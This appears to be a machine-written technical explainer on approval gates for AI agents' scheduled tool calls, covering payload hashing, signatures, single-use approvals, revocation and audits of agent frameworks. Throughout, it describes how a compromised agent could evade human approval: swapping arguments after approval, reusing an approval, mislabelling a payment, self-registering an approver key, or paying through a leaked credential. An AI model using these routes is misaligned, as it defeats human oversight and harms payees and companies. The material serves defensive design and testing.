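# Detecting Changes to an AI Agent's Scheduled Actions Between Approval and Execution

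## What can change while an approved action waits

An AI agent is a language model that can call software tools to send email, move money or change records. Models make mistakes, and hostile text in a web page or an email can steer them. Many systems therefore pause the agent before a consequential call and ask a person to approve it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey that found run-time approval in 15 of 21 production agent systems.

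Many approved tool calls do not run immediately. A payment waits for its due date, a newsletter waits for its sending hour, and a correction to a large database may have to wait until night. A *deferred action* is a tool call that a person approves now and a scheduler or worker process runs later. Other people and programs keep using the same systems in the meantime, so the action that runs can differ from the one the person approved.

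### The life of a deferred action

Suppose an agent in a company's accounts department reads an invoice and proposes a transfer of 18,400 euros to a supplier. A finance manager approves the transfer on Tuesday, and it runs on Friday at nine.

The transfer begins as a tool call that the agent fills in. An action's *payload* is the complete set of values that define it: the tool (a bank transfer), the arguments (amount, currency, invoice number), the target (the supplier) and the run time. The agent writes these values, but whoever wrote the invoice and whoever maintains the supplier list the agent consulted also influenced them.

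The manager reads a screen that a program builds from the stored payload, and the program's developers decide which values appear. In some products the agent writes the text on the screen. Kodathala and colleagues point out that the person then approves a description rather than an action.

When the manager clicks, the system writes an *approval record*, the stored evidence that a named person approved a particular payload. Real records can contain much less. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log entry that reads "Alice approved" but identifies neither the object she reviewed nor the version of the policy she applied. The approval service can write to the approval record, and so can any program with permission to call that service.

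The proposed transfer is stored while it waits for the manager's answer, and the approved transfer is stored until Friday. Product documentation mostly describes the first wait. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop*, for example, describes an approval gate that can hold for months or longer without a running agent. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company software, has the system save a snapshot of the tool name, the parameters and the "resolved entities" (the particular records that the parameters refer to), then resume from it after approval. The paper presents this as a guarantee against drift in the parameters, but the guarantee holds only as long as nobody else can write to the snapshot. In an ordinary company, database administrators, migration and backup jobs, and every service that shares the same database account can write to it.

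The scheduler usually keeps its own entry for the action, with a run time and a count of attempts. Operations staff and the code that retries failed jobs can both edit this entry. If an operator moves the transfer from Friday to Monday because Friday is a bank holiday, the payload has changed, because it includes the run time.

On Friday the *executor*, the component that takes the action from the queue and carries it out, loads the stored values, looks up whatever they refer to and calls the bank. By then the action may have been converted several times. *From Approval to Execution* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual conversions: a program saves the action and reloads it, rebuilds it from a conversation transcript, reattaches it to tool arguments, or fetches it from a long-lived record. Each conversion can introduce a different value, and a check on one copy is of little use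 if the executor reads another. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that the approval component of LangChain, a framework for building agents, and the OpenHands kit for coding agents both run an approved call without rereading the approval policy or the outside state.

### The gap between check and use

Operating-system researchers call the underlying problem *time of check to time of use* (TOCTOU). A program checks a fact, and the fact changes before the program acts on it. The textbook case is a Unix program with administrator's rights that checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file by its name. If the name now refers to a different file, the program writes to a file it never checked. The interval between the check and the opening of the file is tiny, so an attacker needs precise timing to exploit it.

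Agents lengthen the interval between reading a state and acting on it, because the model has to run between one tool call and the next. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, reviewed 66 office tasks by hand and judged that 56 of them contained a step that read some state and a later step that assumed the reading was still accurate. The state could change between those steps, but the figure doesn't show how often it did. In the Slack tasks where they measured it, the average time between the two calls was 1.7 seconds. For an agent that operates a desktop computer from screenshots, *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports a mean of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the click, over ten tasks. The state can change in that time without an attacker. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes web pages that change through their own scripts and timers while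 the agent is still deciding where to click.

Tuesday to Friday is about 72 hours, roughly 150,000 times the 1.7 seconds that Lilienthal and Hong measured. A handful of programs might touch the data in that time, but over three days the day shift, the night jobs, the supplier portal and the accounting system all do. Servers also restart, and the system has to reload the pending action from storage each time. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that keeps pending approvals in a saved checkpoint for this reason. The software may change too. OpenAI's *Human in the loop* notes that a saved run keeps its approvals even if the computer-control tool has been renamed in the meantime. This is convenient for the user, but it means the code that interprets the payload on resumption may differ from the code that was running when the person approved the action.

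The approval can also expire while the action waits. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on approvals for unattended software, has the program refuse an approval after 15 minutes. Under that rule, the approval would lapse on Tuesday afternoon, and a transfer due on Friday would need either an approval that lasts much longer or a fresh one. Somebody may also withdraw the approval or tighten the rules under which the manager gave it. One security advisory that Santos-Grueiro collected concerns a queued action that ran after its owner had tightened the policy. Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* and lists authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever" among four recurring root causes. He presents this as an interpretation of the literature, not a measurement, but it describes the Friday transfer well.

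A long wait has the advantage of leaving time to check for changes, whereas a 1.7-second gap closes before anyone can review it. Between Tuesday and Friday, a nightly job can compare the stored transfer with the approval record three times, and there is still a working day left to telephone the manager. But a comparison on Thursday night doesn't show that the transfer is unchanged at nine on Friday, and even a comparison at nine leaves a short gap before the bank receives the instruction. Harmless edits also have time to accumulate over three days, so a detector that raises an alarm at every difference will raise more alarms the longer an action waits.

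### Four kinds of difference

A *payload change* is a difference between the stored values that the approver approved and those that the executor carries out. A *state change* alters something the payload refers to, such as a payee record, a mailing list, or a set of database rows, while the payload itself stays the same. A *display mismatch* is a difference between what the approver saw and the payload that the system stored or signed, and it can exist before the wait begins. *Approval reuse* means using one approval for a second execution or for a different action.

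| Kind of difference | Transfer | Email | Bulk data change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload change | The stored amount is 18,400 euros on Tuesday and 81,400 on Friday | The stored text has a new paragraph | The stored filter selected customers inactive for five years and now selects those inactive for one |
| State change | The payload still names the same supplier record, which now holds another account number | The message still goes to "regional managers", a list with new members | The filter is the same but now matches many more rows |
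| Display mismatch | The screen showed a trade name that two companies share, and the stored payee is the other company | The screen showed one recipient, and the stored message also has a blind copy | The screen described a clean-up of old records, and the stored command deletes them for good |
| Approval reuse | The bank receives the transfer twice on one approval | The approval for March's newsletter serves for April's | The approval for the test database serves for the live one |

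Whether a change counts as a payload change or a state change depends on what the designer chose to store. If the transfer's payload holds the supplier's account number, nobody can redirect the money without changing the payload. If it holds only a reference to the supplier's record, an edit to that record redirects the money and leaves the payload identical. The drawback of storing the number is that the transfer will go to the old account even when the supplier really has moved banks. Changes to supplier details are often routine, but they are also a familiar means of payment fraud. The designer faces the same choice with the mailing list and the database filter, where the payload can store either the list itself or the rule for making it.

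Approval reuse needs its own test, because a duplicate action can match the approved one exactly. Zhu and colleagues formalize this by letting *S* be the set of actions that an approval *G* allows and *X* the set that the executor carries out under *G*. The requirement *X* ⊆ *S* excludes a changed amount or payee, but not a second payment of the same 18,400 euros to the same supplier, since that action is also in *S*. A separate condition, *N* ≤ *b*, limits the number of successful uses *N*, with *b* = 1 for a one-off approval. A detector needs to check both conditions, because comparing values alone would miss a duplicate and counting uses alone would miss a single transfer to the wrong account.

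An approval can also fail when none of the four kinds of change occurs. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories, all since fixed, in which an agent product took an action outside the scope of an approval or an operator's policy. In five, the approval stayed in force after something had changed: the content of a script, the program that a command name pointed to, the target of a file link, a configuration entry, or the policy in the queued case above. In the other twelve, nothing changed, but the approval had never covered what ran, for instance because the screen left out some of the arguments. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, OpenClaw, and the selection rules excluded several related kinds of flaw, so these counts don't indicate how often each problem happens. They do show that comparing the state at approval with the state at execution can miss a defect that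 was already present at approval.

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a working draft about coding agents, describes a case with no adversary. A developer approves an exact command that saves a set of changes to a code repository. The repository contains a hook, a small script that runs automatically before every save and adds all other edited files to the set. The agent issued the approved command unchanged, but in 9 of 20 runs the save included a file that the developer had not meant to include. Wang planted the hook, so that rate describes the test set-up and not everyday use. Comparing payloads could not have revealed the problem, because the hook was not part of the payload. Wang sorts such failures into six classes, some of which fit the four kinds above. An approval from one session used in another, or one agent's approval used by a second agent, is approval reuse, and a misleading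 description is a display mismatch.

The approval itself can also be withdrawn or expire. If the manager cancels her approval on Thursday, the payload and everything it refers to stay the same, so a program that checks only those will let the transfer go through. The executor also has to check the approval's status on Friday.

### Who or what makes the change

The same difference can have quite different causes, and the stored values seldom reveal which.

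The agent may generate the action again after approval. According to LangChain's documentation, when a paused workflow resumes, the step that contained the pause reruns from its beginning. If that step called the model to compose the payload before the pause, the model composes the payload again and may produce different words or values. The best available measurement is fairly reassuring. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents ask before acting, answered each request with a fixed approval and let the agent continue. Every tool call that followed used the tool under discussion, and in a human audit all 40 sampled calls were equivalent to the proposed one. However, a sample that small is compatible with a true failure rate of around 7 percent, and the agents continued at once rather than three days later with new material to read. The wording of arguments also varied. One model, Qwen,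 strictly matched the proposal in only 6 of the 10 calls that allowed the comparison, so a strict check would have stopped some harmless calls. A system that stores the call, instead of asking the model for it again, avoids this problem.

Another process may edit the record as part of its normal work. For example, a migration job might change the format of a date field, or a synchronization job might overwrite the supplier table from a master copy. Such changes tend to affect many queued actions at once, which makes them easier to recognize.

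Someone with proper access may make a legitimate correction while the action waits. Suppose an accounts clerk notices a typing error in the invoice number on Wednesday and fixes it. The manager approved a different payload, and the clerk's permission to edit the database doesn't allow her to approve transfers. Kodathala and colleagues treat an edit by the approver as a legitimate way to change the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues also specify how to record such an edit. The system stores fingerprints of the version before the edit, the edit itself and the version after it, and any later change invalidates the approval. Under that rule, the clerk's correction has to go back to the manager.

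A change can also be hostile. In their audit of agent software, Kodathala and colleagues rank the parties who could make a change by how much access they have. The lowest level is the approver, who may edit the action openly. Next is anyone who can call the interface that resumes a paused run, and the highest is anyone who can write directly to the store that holds the paused run. A compromised agent may have either of the last two levels of access, depending on what its host computer can reach. A design can withstand callers of the resume interface and still fail against someone who can write to the store, so "protected against changes after approval" means little unless the designer says which party the design protects against.

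### What a detector has to trust

Four methods detect these differences. Hashing computes a short, fixed-length fingerprint of the payload, called a digest, at approval and again at execution, then compares the two. A re-check automatically compares current values or state with those in the approval record just before execution. Re-confirmation means asking a person to approve the action again before it runs. Logging records approval, queueing and execution so that people or software can compare the records afterwards.

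All of these detection methods compare two pieces of data, and the comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two are independent. If one database account can write to both the queue and the approval records, whoever controls that account can make them match, and the detector will report no change. Re-checking a supplier's account number has the same weakness if the earlier number is stored in the table that someone has altered.

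Four sets of researchers list the components they trust, and every list includes the executor, under one name or another, but not the agent. Zhu and colleagues trust the approval store, the secret key that protects its entries and the final executor. Kodathala and colleagues trust the computer that holds the queue and carries out the calls, together with the approver's phone and the signing device inside it. Bindschaedler and colleagues trust four software components, including the one that writes to the approval ledger and the one that performs the external action, and say that control of any one of the four defeats the guarantee. Santos-Grueiro's list includes the services that report the current state of approvals and records, which a re-check needs. His guarantee does not cover any fact that the policy's author forgot to declare.

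To catch a mismatch between what the screen shows and what is signed, the trusted set has to include the program that draws the screen. Kodathala and colleagues concede that in their own design, where the manager signs on a phone, the signing device does not display what it signs, so a malicious page could show one transfer and obtain a signature for another. If the transfer waits several days, the system also depends on accurate clocks, since a wrong clock can make an expired approval valid again or cause the transfer to run early.

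The executor also has to be the only route to the bank. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that before agents, the person who approved a change to a code repository usually held the credential that carried it out, so approval and execution were hard to separate. Now an agent's process may hold that credential while a person reviews the change elsewhere, and common coding tools leave the user's credentials within the agent's reach. If the accounts agent has a copy of the bank credential, it can pay the supplier on Wednesday without going through the queue, and on Friday every comparison of the waiting transfer will still show that it matches what the manager approved.

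## Hashing and signing the approved payload: what proofs establish

A *binding* links an approval to one payload, so the approval is invalid for any other. Designers usually build it from a digest of the payload, and often have the approver sign that digest. For the supplier transfer, the binding is meant to let the executor tell on Friday whether the stored transfer is the one the finance manager approved on Tuesday, even if somebody has edited the queue since.

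### From payload to digest

The designer starts by listing every field that affects what happens. For the transfer, these are the tool, the paying account, the supplier's account number, the amount, the currency, the invoice number and the run time. If a field is missing from the list, changing it does not change the digest.

Agent Step-Up (ASU), Kodathala and colleagues' approval gateway, runs on a separate computer between the agent and its tools. Its description of an action includes the tool, the kind of effect (such as sending or paying), all arguments and their types, every recipient or account in those arguments, the user, session and agent, and the issue and expiry times. It omits the agent's own explanation. Each tool has a fixed list of permitted arguments, and the gateway refuses any call containing others.

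IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft format for records of agent decisions, defines a much looser hash over four fields: the agent, the type of action, the required scope and a timestamp. The hash is meant to show when two monitoring systems have evaluated the same action. It would not work as a binding for payments, because two transfers that match on those four fields get the same hash even if they pay different accounts.

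The fields then need a *canonical form*, a single agreed byte encoding. Software often stores a payload as JSON, a text format of names and values that allows the same data to be written in many ways. Two programs might put the amount and currency in a different order, or write the same number as 18400 and 1.84e4. A hash function works on bytes, so each version produces a different digest. AegisAgent's *0003 aegis jcs 1 canonicalization* (2026), a design record from a small project, explains that its approval check works only if four programs, in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust, compute identical bytes for the same action.

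RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), defines a single way to write the same JSON data. It sorts the field names, removes optional spaces and prescribes how to write numbers and special characters. A program can remove other differences before this step by standardizing the values. For example, ASU converts email addresses to lower case, so changing their capitalization doesn't alter the digest.

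Number formatting is a common cause of mismatched hashes. A design document for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, Architecture Decision Record 0030 (ADR 0030), ties each approval to an RFC 8785 digest of the whole action. However, Kodathala and colleagues note that the toolkit's code writes floating-point numbers in Python's style. Python writes 18400.0 where RFC 8785 requires 18400. Of five sample numbers, three would hash differently in a verifier written in another language. If the toolkit computed the digest on Tuesday and such a verifier recomputed it on Friday, the verifier could refuse an unchanged transfer. This false alarm doesn't help an attacker, because the mismatch doesn't make a changed amount look unchanged.

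HARP Protocol's *HARP-CORE Specification* avoids the problem by discouraging floating-point numbers and storing fractions as text. The designer then has to choose a fixed number of decimal places, because "18400" and "18400.00" are different text. Storing amounts as whole cents would also work.

An encoding can also give two different messages the same bytes, which is more dangerous than giving one message two different encodings. If a program joins an approval number directly to a random value, approval 12 with value 345 and approval 123 with value 45 both become 12345, so a signature on one would also be valid for the other. ASU encodes these items as a canonical JSON object, which keeps the boundaries between them.

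With the encoding fixed, the system computes the digest using SHA-256, a standard hash function with a 256-bit output. Call Tuesday's payload *P1*. Its digest is

*h1* = SHA-256(JCS(*P1*)).

Suppose that by Friday the queue holds *P2*, which differs from *P1* in one digit of the account number. The executor computes *h2* from *P2*, finds that *h2* ≠ *h1* and stops. Two different payloads could share a SHA-256 digest, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair. The digests don't show which digit changed or whether the change matters, so an investigator also needs a saved copy of *P1*.

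### Hashes, keyed hashes and signatures

The comparison is useful only if *h1* is still Tuesday's value. Computing a SHA-256 digest requires no secret, so anyone who can edit both the payload and the digest stored beside it can make them match. A digest stored beside the payload can reveal a damaged record or a migration job that rewrote the payload without updating the digest, but not a deliberate change by someone who knows how the table works. The same digest would be much better evidence if it were stored where the queue's writers have no write access.

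A *keyed hash*, usually an HMAC (hash-based message authentication code), mixes a secret key into the computation. A database administrator without the key can alter the payload but can't produce the matching code. But the service that checks the code needs the same key, so it could have produced the code itself.

With a *public-key signature*, the approver's device holds a private key and uses it to sign. Everyone else uses the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them.

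| Stored with the payload | Who can produce a valid value for a changed payload | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain digest | Anyone who can write to the stored digest | Anyone |
| HMAC | Anyone who holds the secret key, including the services that check it | Holders of the key |
| Approver's signature | Anyone who controls the private key, or who can register another key in the approver's name | Anyone who knows the right public key |

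The list of public keys needs as much protection as the private keys. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a format for signed approvals and considers an operator that runs both the approval service and the list. The operator can't forge the manager's signature, but it can register its own key under her name. Schrock therefore requires the customer's organization to sign the list, or a second party to countersign each new entry. He also grades approvals by who holds the private key, with the highest grade for keys kept inside a phone or security key. If the operator signs on the manager's behalf, the result counts only as the operator's assertion that she approved.

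### Signing once and running once

A signature over *h1* alone would not prevent approval reuse, since the same signature would fit a second identical payment. The signed message therefore also needs an identifier for this approval, an expiry time and a *nonce*, a random value that the system uses only once. ASU has the manager's phone sign a value *c*:

*c* = SHA-256(JCS({tag, *h1*, *id*, *n*, *g*})).

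The tag identifies the format version, *id* is the approval's identifier, and *n* is the nonce. The last item, *g*, is empty unless the manager also grants permission for similar actions later. The expiry is part of the action's description, so *h1* already covers it.

For the transfer, the agent proposes the payment, and the gateway stores *P1*, computes *h1* and returns only the approval's identifier to the agent. The manager opens a page on her phone that shows the values in *P1*. When she approves, the phone asks for a fingerprint or PIN, then signs a message containing *c* with a *passkey*, a private key that it keeps for this website. The gateway stores the signature after verifying it with her public key. When the agent later presents the identifier, the gateway marks the approval as used and executes its own stored copy of the action. If the agent sends the arguments again and their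 digest differs from *h1*, the gateway executes nothing.

For a deferred action, the scheduler, rather than the agent, would present the identifier. ASU treats its own store as trusted, but the accounts department can't trust its queue because several services write to it. So on Friday the executor has to recompute the digest from the stored copy and verify the signature again before it runs anything.

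The bank could do the checking itself. In another mode, ASU issues a short-lived signed token containing the digest, the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number, and the receiving system verifies the token. Schrock likewise thinks the strongest arrangement is for the system that performs the action to do the verification.

Checking that an approval is unused and marking it as used must be one indivisible step. Otherwise, two workers could each find the approval unused and send the payment. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who wrote *Approval Laundering*) describes a gate that does this in one database transaction, which marks the nonce as used, updates any spending limit and writes a receipt. The gate releases the action only after the database has saved all three.

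The bank is outside that transaction. If the gate's computer fails after the save and before the call, the approval has been used but the supplier hasn't been paid. Wang tested this by killing the process at that point. The gate rejected a second use of the same approval, and a recovery program completed the action from a saved copy of the original request. This recovery depends on the receiving service recognizing a repeated request, as the storage service in the experiment could. Single use therefore ensures that an action starts at most once, but it doesn't ensure that the action happens. If a bank's reply gets lost, the executor still has to find out whether the money moved.

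The single-use limit also applies only among programs that share the same record of used approvals. If a company keeps separate records in databases in Frankfurt and Dublin, its programs could accept the same approval once in each city.

### Approvals that wait for days

These designs are mostly meant for actions that run within minutes of approval. ZeroGate's experimental passes were valid for five minutes, and the example in Schrock's draft expires after fifteen. With either limit, the executor would correctly refuse Friday's transfer.

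One remedy is to sign on Tuesday with a validity period that starts on Friday at nine and ends at, say, noon. A ZeroGate pass has both a start time and an end time, so its format can express this. Wang gives a scheduled upload as an example: a team finishes a report early, a service approves the exact file and destination, and the gate checks both at the release time. This is only an illustration, and Wang did not measure it. The manager's deadline for answering should be a separate limit. An approval request may expire after fifteen minutes without limiting how long her answer remains valid.

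*Revocation* is harder because a signature still verifies after the signer withdraws her approval. The executor therefore has to check a current source to see whether the approval stands. Wang points out that a gate cut off from that source can't tell whether the approval has been revoked. It can refuse to act until the connection returns, or act on information that may be out of date. A prior agreement with the source can limit how old that information may be. Schrock defines a separate result, "indeterminate", for cases where a required status is unavailable, and forbids the verifier to treat it as success.

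The company's rules may also change during the wait. Schrock includes a digest of the approval policy in what the manager signs and has the verifier compare it with the current policy. If a rule has been tightened, this check stops the queued transfer. It would have prevented the stale-policy failure in Santos-Grueiro's collection. However, any edit to the policy text, even a spelling correction, invalidates every approval still waiting under it.

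Signing keys can also change before an approved action runs. Suppose the manager replaces her phone on Thursday and the company retires her old key. If the executor accepts only her current key, it will reject valid approvals she signed with the old one. Schrock's format keeps the old key's validity dates, and the verifier uses the key that was valid when the approval was issued. This works for a routine replacement, but if a thief has the old phone, the company also has to review the pending approvals and cancel any it doubts. An HMAC system must similarly keep each old secret until the last action approved under it has run.

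A software update can cause the same problem even when no key has changed. If a new release encodes dates differently, every queued payload produces a different digest. The approval record should therefore include the encoding version, and the executor should keep the old version available until the queue has cleared.

A legitimate edit, such as the clerk's correction to the invoice number, also changes the digest, so the manager has to approve again. Wang applies the rule even to changes that look safer, so approval for a refund of 40 units doesn't permit a refund of 30. ASU offers some flexibility through the permission for similar actions, *g*. The gateway fixes every argument at its approved value unless the permission expressly frees it. Only an amount up to a limit or a text up to a certain length can be freed, so recipients and account numbers always stay fixed. But the permission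 covers a single session with the agent, so it may not help much with an edit three days later.

### ASU's proofs and tests

Kodathala and colleagues modeled ASU in Tamarin, a program that tries to prove that a protocol has a given property for any number of sessions, or to find a sequence of messages that violates it. In their model, the agent is the attacker. It chooses every tool call and writes all explanatory text, sees everything the gateway sends back, and can send the gateway any message, but it cannot break the hash function or forge a signature.

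The 53 properties to check, called *lemmas*, cover seven models: ASU, four weaker forms of approval, a version of ASU without single use, and a version with a shared-key code in place of the signature. All 53 lemmas gave the expected result, but some were expected to fail, so not all of them are guarantees.

The central lemma states that if the gateway executes an action under an approval, the manager approved that same action beforehand. Another limits each approval to one execution. A further lemma states that an outsider who has only the manager's public key, such as an auditor, will accept a record only if the manager's device signed exactly that digest for exactly that approval. The researchers also checked that the model allows approved actions to run, since a gateway that never executed anything would satisfy the safety lemmas trivially.

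The central lemma rests on three hypotheses, and the researchers removed each in turn to see what would break.

- **H1: the person decides from the values on the card and ignores the agent's explanation.** Without H1, Tamarin finds an attack in which the agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice". The person approves a payment she didn't intend. Her signature still covers the true digest.
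- **H2: only the holder of the device can register a user's first key.** Without H2, the agent registers a key for a user who has none and then approves its own calls. The lemmas about signatures fail as well, because the key no longer belongs to the person.
- **H3: the page that asks for the signature shows the action whose digest it submits.** Without H3, a dishonest page can create a display mismatch. The record still proves which digest the device signed, but it no longer proves that the person approved what the digest stands for.

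The single-use lemma does not depend on any of these. Removing single use from the model made only that lemma fail, and replacing the signature with a shared-key code made only the lemma about outsiders fail. The company's own gateway can therefore detect the changed digit in the account number with a keyed hash, as long as the key stays secret. A signature is necessary when someone must check the approval without trusting the gateway.

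For deferred actions, the model's most serious omission is an expiry time for approvals. The researchers left it out because each approval has a fresh identifier, which already prevents reuse in the model. This simplification is fair for single use, but it means no lemma rules out running an approved action a month late.

The scripted tests used the actual gateway. A program stood in for the manager and her phone, and a mock ledger recorded what ran. In one test, a compromised agent replaced the arguments after approval. In another, it reused an approval to make an 80-dollar payment run twice. A third test redirected a file link after approval. All three attacks succeeded every time when the approval named only the session or the run, and failed every time against ASU. One-time codes also failed to stop the substitution and link attacks, because a code isn't tied to the action it unlocks.

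The whole suite ran 27,108 trials, but the sample size matters little for these attacks because a program that compares digests correctly will do so on every run. Kodathala and colleagues call the result expected. It shows that their code follows the design in the cases they scripted. In their separate attack tests, Microsoft's ADR 0030 code also rejected a substituted action and accepted each approval only once.

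The phone and its signature made no measurable difference to the outcome. A confirmation screen on the agent's own computer, drawn by trusted code but without a signature, gave the same result as ASU in 137 of 140 comparisons. The other three involved the permission for similar actions, which the simpler version didn't offer. The protection against changes came from storing the exact action and comparing it. None of these experiments compromised the screen of the agent's computer, the case where a separate phone ought to help.

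Verifying an approval on a laptop took a median of only 3.4 milliseconds, excluding network delays and the time a person needs to decide.

### How Agenra, ZeroGate and the receipts draft compare

A binding can work without a hash. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for agents' permissions with an enforcement core written in Lean, a system in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. A reviewer can issue a permit for one exact call. The permit lists the operation, the arguments with their types, and an internal identity for each stored value that the call uses. The core holds both the permit and the proposed call, so it compares them field by field without a digest. Hashing is more useful when the approval must be sent to another machine or signed.

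Their theorem about exact calls covers every call for which the application requires a permit. Before such a call runs, it has passed all the other policy checks and consumed an unused permit that matches it exactly and was issued earlier in the same task. Each permit works for only one call, and a call that fails still uses up its permit. The theorem assumes that only trusted code issues permits, that stored values never change, that no call bypasses the core, and that calls run one at a time.

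Unlike a digest, Agenra gives a recomputed summary a new identity even if the text is the same, so the old permit doesn't cover it. An agent that rebuilt the supplier transfer on Friday would need a new approval even if every value were the same. This protects well against approval reuse, but it suits a queue only if the queue preserves the original values. The theorem also covers only a single task from a fresh start, and the underlying model excludes resets. It doesn't cover a transfer that spans several server restarts unless the system restores its earlier state exactly.

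Shivakumar and colleagues tested the approvals in a small application that emails a report. They ran five sequences of calls under three policies and on two versions of the software. One sequence reused an approval, and another obtained a second approval. In all 30 runs, the messages sent and the permits used matched the policy in force.

ZeroGate asks whether an early approval would still be the right decision at the time of execution, and this is closer to the problem of the waiting transfer. A service examines the exact action and signs a pass for it. Later the gate rebuilds the action from the request that is about to go out, compares it with the pass and marks the pass as used. Wang proves that if the gate admits an action, a fresh review at that moment would also have authorized it, but only under six assumptions:

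1. The approving service judged correctly and its signature is authentic.
2. The pass covers every fact whose change could alter the decision.
3. The program that rebuilds the action reports it faithfully and sends exactly what it reported.
4. The facts that the gate consults are current.
5. The remaining checks, such as expiry, are sound.
6. Marking the pass as used is indivisible and survives a crash.

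The fourth assumption matters most over a three-day wait, and Wang says his software doesn't ensure that it holds. The gate compares the pass with a local snapshot of the policy and state, and the two can match even when both are out of date. In the experiment, the state digest initially covered the storage service's configuration but not the current contents of the storage.

The experiment made 4,800 small file writes to Microsoft's Azure cloud. All completed, and the stored bytes matched the approved digests. Preparing the pass in advance shortened the final check. With preparation, 95 percent of checks finished within about 10 to 11 milliseconds, compared with 25 to 334 milliseconds when the gate requested approval at the last moment. The experiment provides little evidence about delays between approval and execution, because even in the slowest group the average prepared write took only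 4.3 seconds from the start of preparation to the final verification.

Schrock's receipts draft has the least formal standing of the three. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and Schrock, of the company EMILIA Protocol, submitted it as an individual. The August 2026 version is its eleventh revision and expires on 10 February 2027. Its first page is labeled "Standards Track" because Schrock hopes for that status, not because the IETF has granted it.

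The draft addresses two problems that the other designs hardly touch. The first is that when a payment needs several approvers, someone might combine signatures from different rounds of approval to reach the required number. To prevent this, everything the approvers sign includes a random value specific to that round. The party that relies on the approval, or a component it trusts, must issue and register that value. The second problem is providing evidence that outsiders can check. After execution, the system assembles a receipt that an auditor can verify using public keys and the signed state of a log, without contacting the company.

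According to Schrock, verifying such a receipt offline doesn't establish that the approval is still in force, that no other system also used it, that the approver understood it, or even that the action took place. Schrock's draft says that its state machine has machine-checked models, and it requires implementers to publish test results for a list of hostile cases, including an approval for one action presented with another. These requirements are sensible, but they aren't evidence that any product meets them.

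### What lies outside the proofs

State changes after approval are the largest gap. If the payload only refers to the supplier's record and that record changes, the executor can satisfy every lemma about binding and still pay the wrong account. Storing the account number in the payload closes the gap for that field, and ASU does something similar with file links, which it can resolve before hashing. Agenra instead compares the recipient with an address from a designated directory. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised directory can supply a wrong address even when the core follows its rule correctly.

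A proof about a design also does little to rule out errors in the program. The Tamarin analysis of ASU covers a short model, not the roughly 5,600 lines of Python in the gateway. Agenra's proofs do cover the compiled functions that make the decisions, but the surrounding Python code still has to call the tool with exactly the arguments that the core checked.

Wang reports a bug of this kind. An earlier version of his gate read the clock before waiting for its turn to write to the database, so a pass could expire during the wait and still be accepted. The rule against expired passes was correct, but the program applied it too early. Wang found the fault with a test that held up the database until a pass had expired, then fixed it and repeated his experiments. Such a fault would appear in a busy queue, such as at nine on Friday morning when many transfers are due at once.

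The theorems also do not cover wrongful refusals. They limit what the executor may run, so a gate that rejected half of all valid transfers would still satisfy them. Wang states his result in one direction for this reason. A company that queues payments for days needs to know how often encoding differences, policy edits and routine corrections will stop a valid transfer, but none of these works measured that over delays that long.

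## Audits of released agent frameworks

Instead of building its own approval gateway, a company can use the approval feature of an agent *framework*, a software library that runs the model, calls its tools and can pause until a person answers. The framework saves the paused run and reloads it later. How it does this determines whether Friday's transfer goes to the account number the finance manager approved or to whatever number the saved run contains by then.

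### How a framework pauses and resumes

OpenAI's Agents SDK lets a developer mark a tool as needing approval, always or only for certain arguments. When the model proposes a call to that tool, the SDK checks for a decision stored in the run. If there is none, it stops and returns a list of pending calls with their arguments. The developer's program shows the list to a person, marks each call as approved or rejected in an object called RunState, and passes the object back to continue the run. For long waits, OpenAI suggests converting RunState to text and keeping it in a database or queue, which puts the arguments and the approval in the same place.

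LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, runs an agent as a series of steps that share state. When a step pauses to ask a question, LangGraph saves the shared state and waits indefinitely for a program to supply an answer and the saved thread's identifier, according to LangChain's *Interrupts*. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) keeps a history of events for each session. An answer must include the identifier of its request, according to Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*.

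Because LangGraph reruns the whole paused step on resumption, LangChain warns against adding a "pending approval" entry to an audit log before the approval request. Each rerun would add another entry, so the log would contain at least two requests for one transfer.

A step with several questions can fail more seriously, because LangGraph matches saved answers to questions by their order. Suppose a manager reviews a list of transfers one at a time within a single step. She approves the first transfer, and a colleague removes it from the list before she answers the next question. When the step restarts, LangGraph applies her approval of the removed transfer to the one that is now first. LangChain tells developers not to loop over lists that can change.

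In the *Agent-First Tool API* design, the agent receives an identifier for the pending approval and can work on other tasks while it waits. This keeps one slow approval from blocking everything else, but an agent with write access to the supplier list could edit the supplier's record while its own transfer awaits approval.

### The audit of ten runtimes

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues audited ten *runtimes*, the software that runs an agent and its tools. They wrote a small test program, or probe, for each runtime and replaced the language model with a stub so the results wouldn't depend on how a model behaves. They ran nine of the runtimes and read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw, because it needs a real model to operate.

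They graded binding by which of their three levels of access let someone change what ran after approval. Edits by the approver did not count as a fault. A runtime failed if callers of its resume interface could make changes. It got a partial result if they could not but someone with write access to the store could, and it passed if neither could.

CrewAI and AutoGen each have two approval features, so the audit has twelve rows. Binding was measurable in eight of them, of which three passed, one had a partial result and four failed.

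| Runtime and version | What runs after approval | Binding | Single use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | The approved arguments; it rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ | Pass | Partial |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5, code approval | Exactly the approved code | Pass | Pass |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | The arguments kept on the server | Pass | Not applicable |
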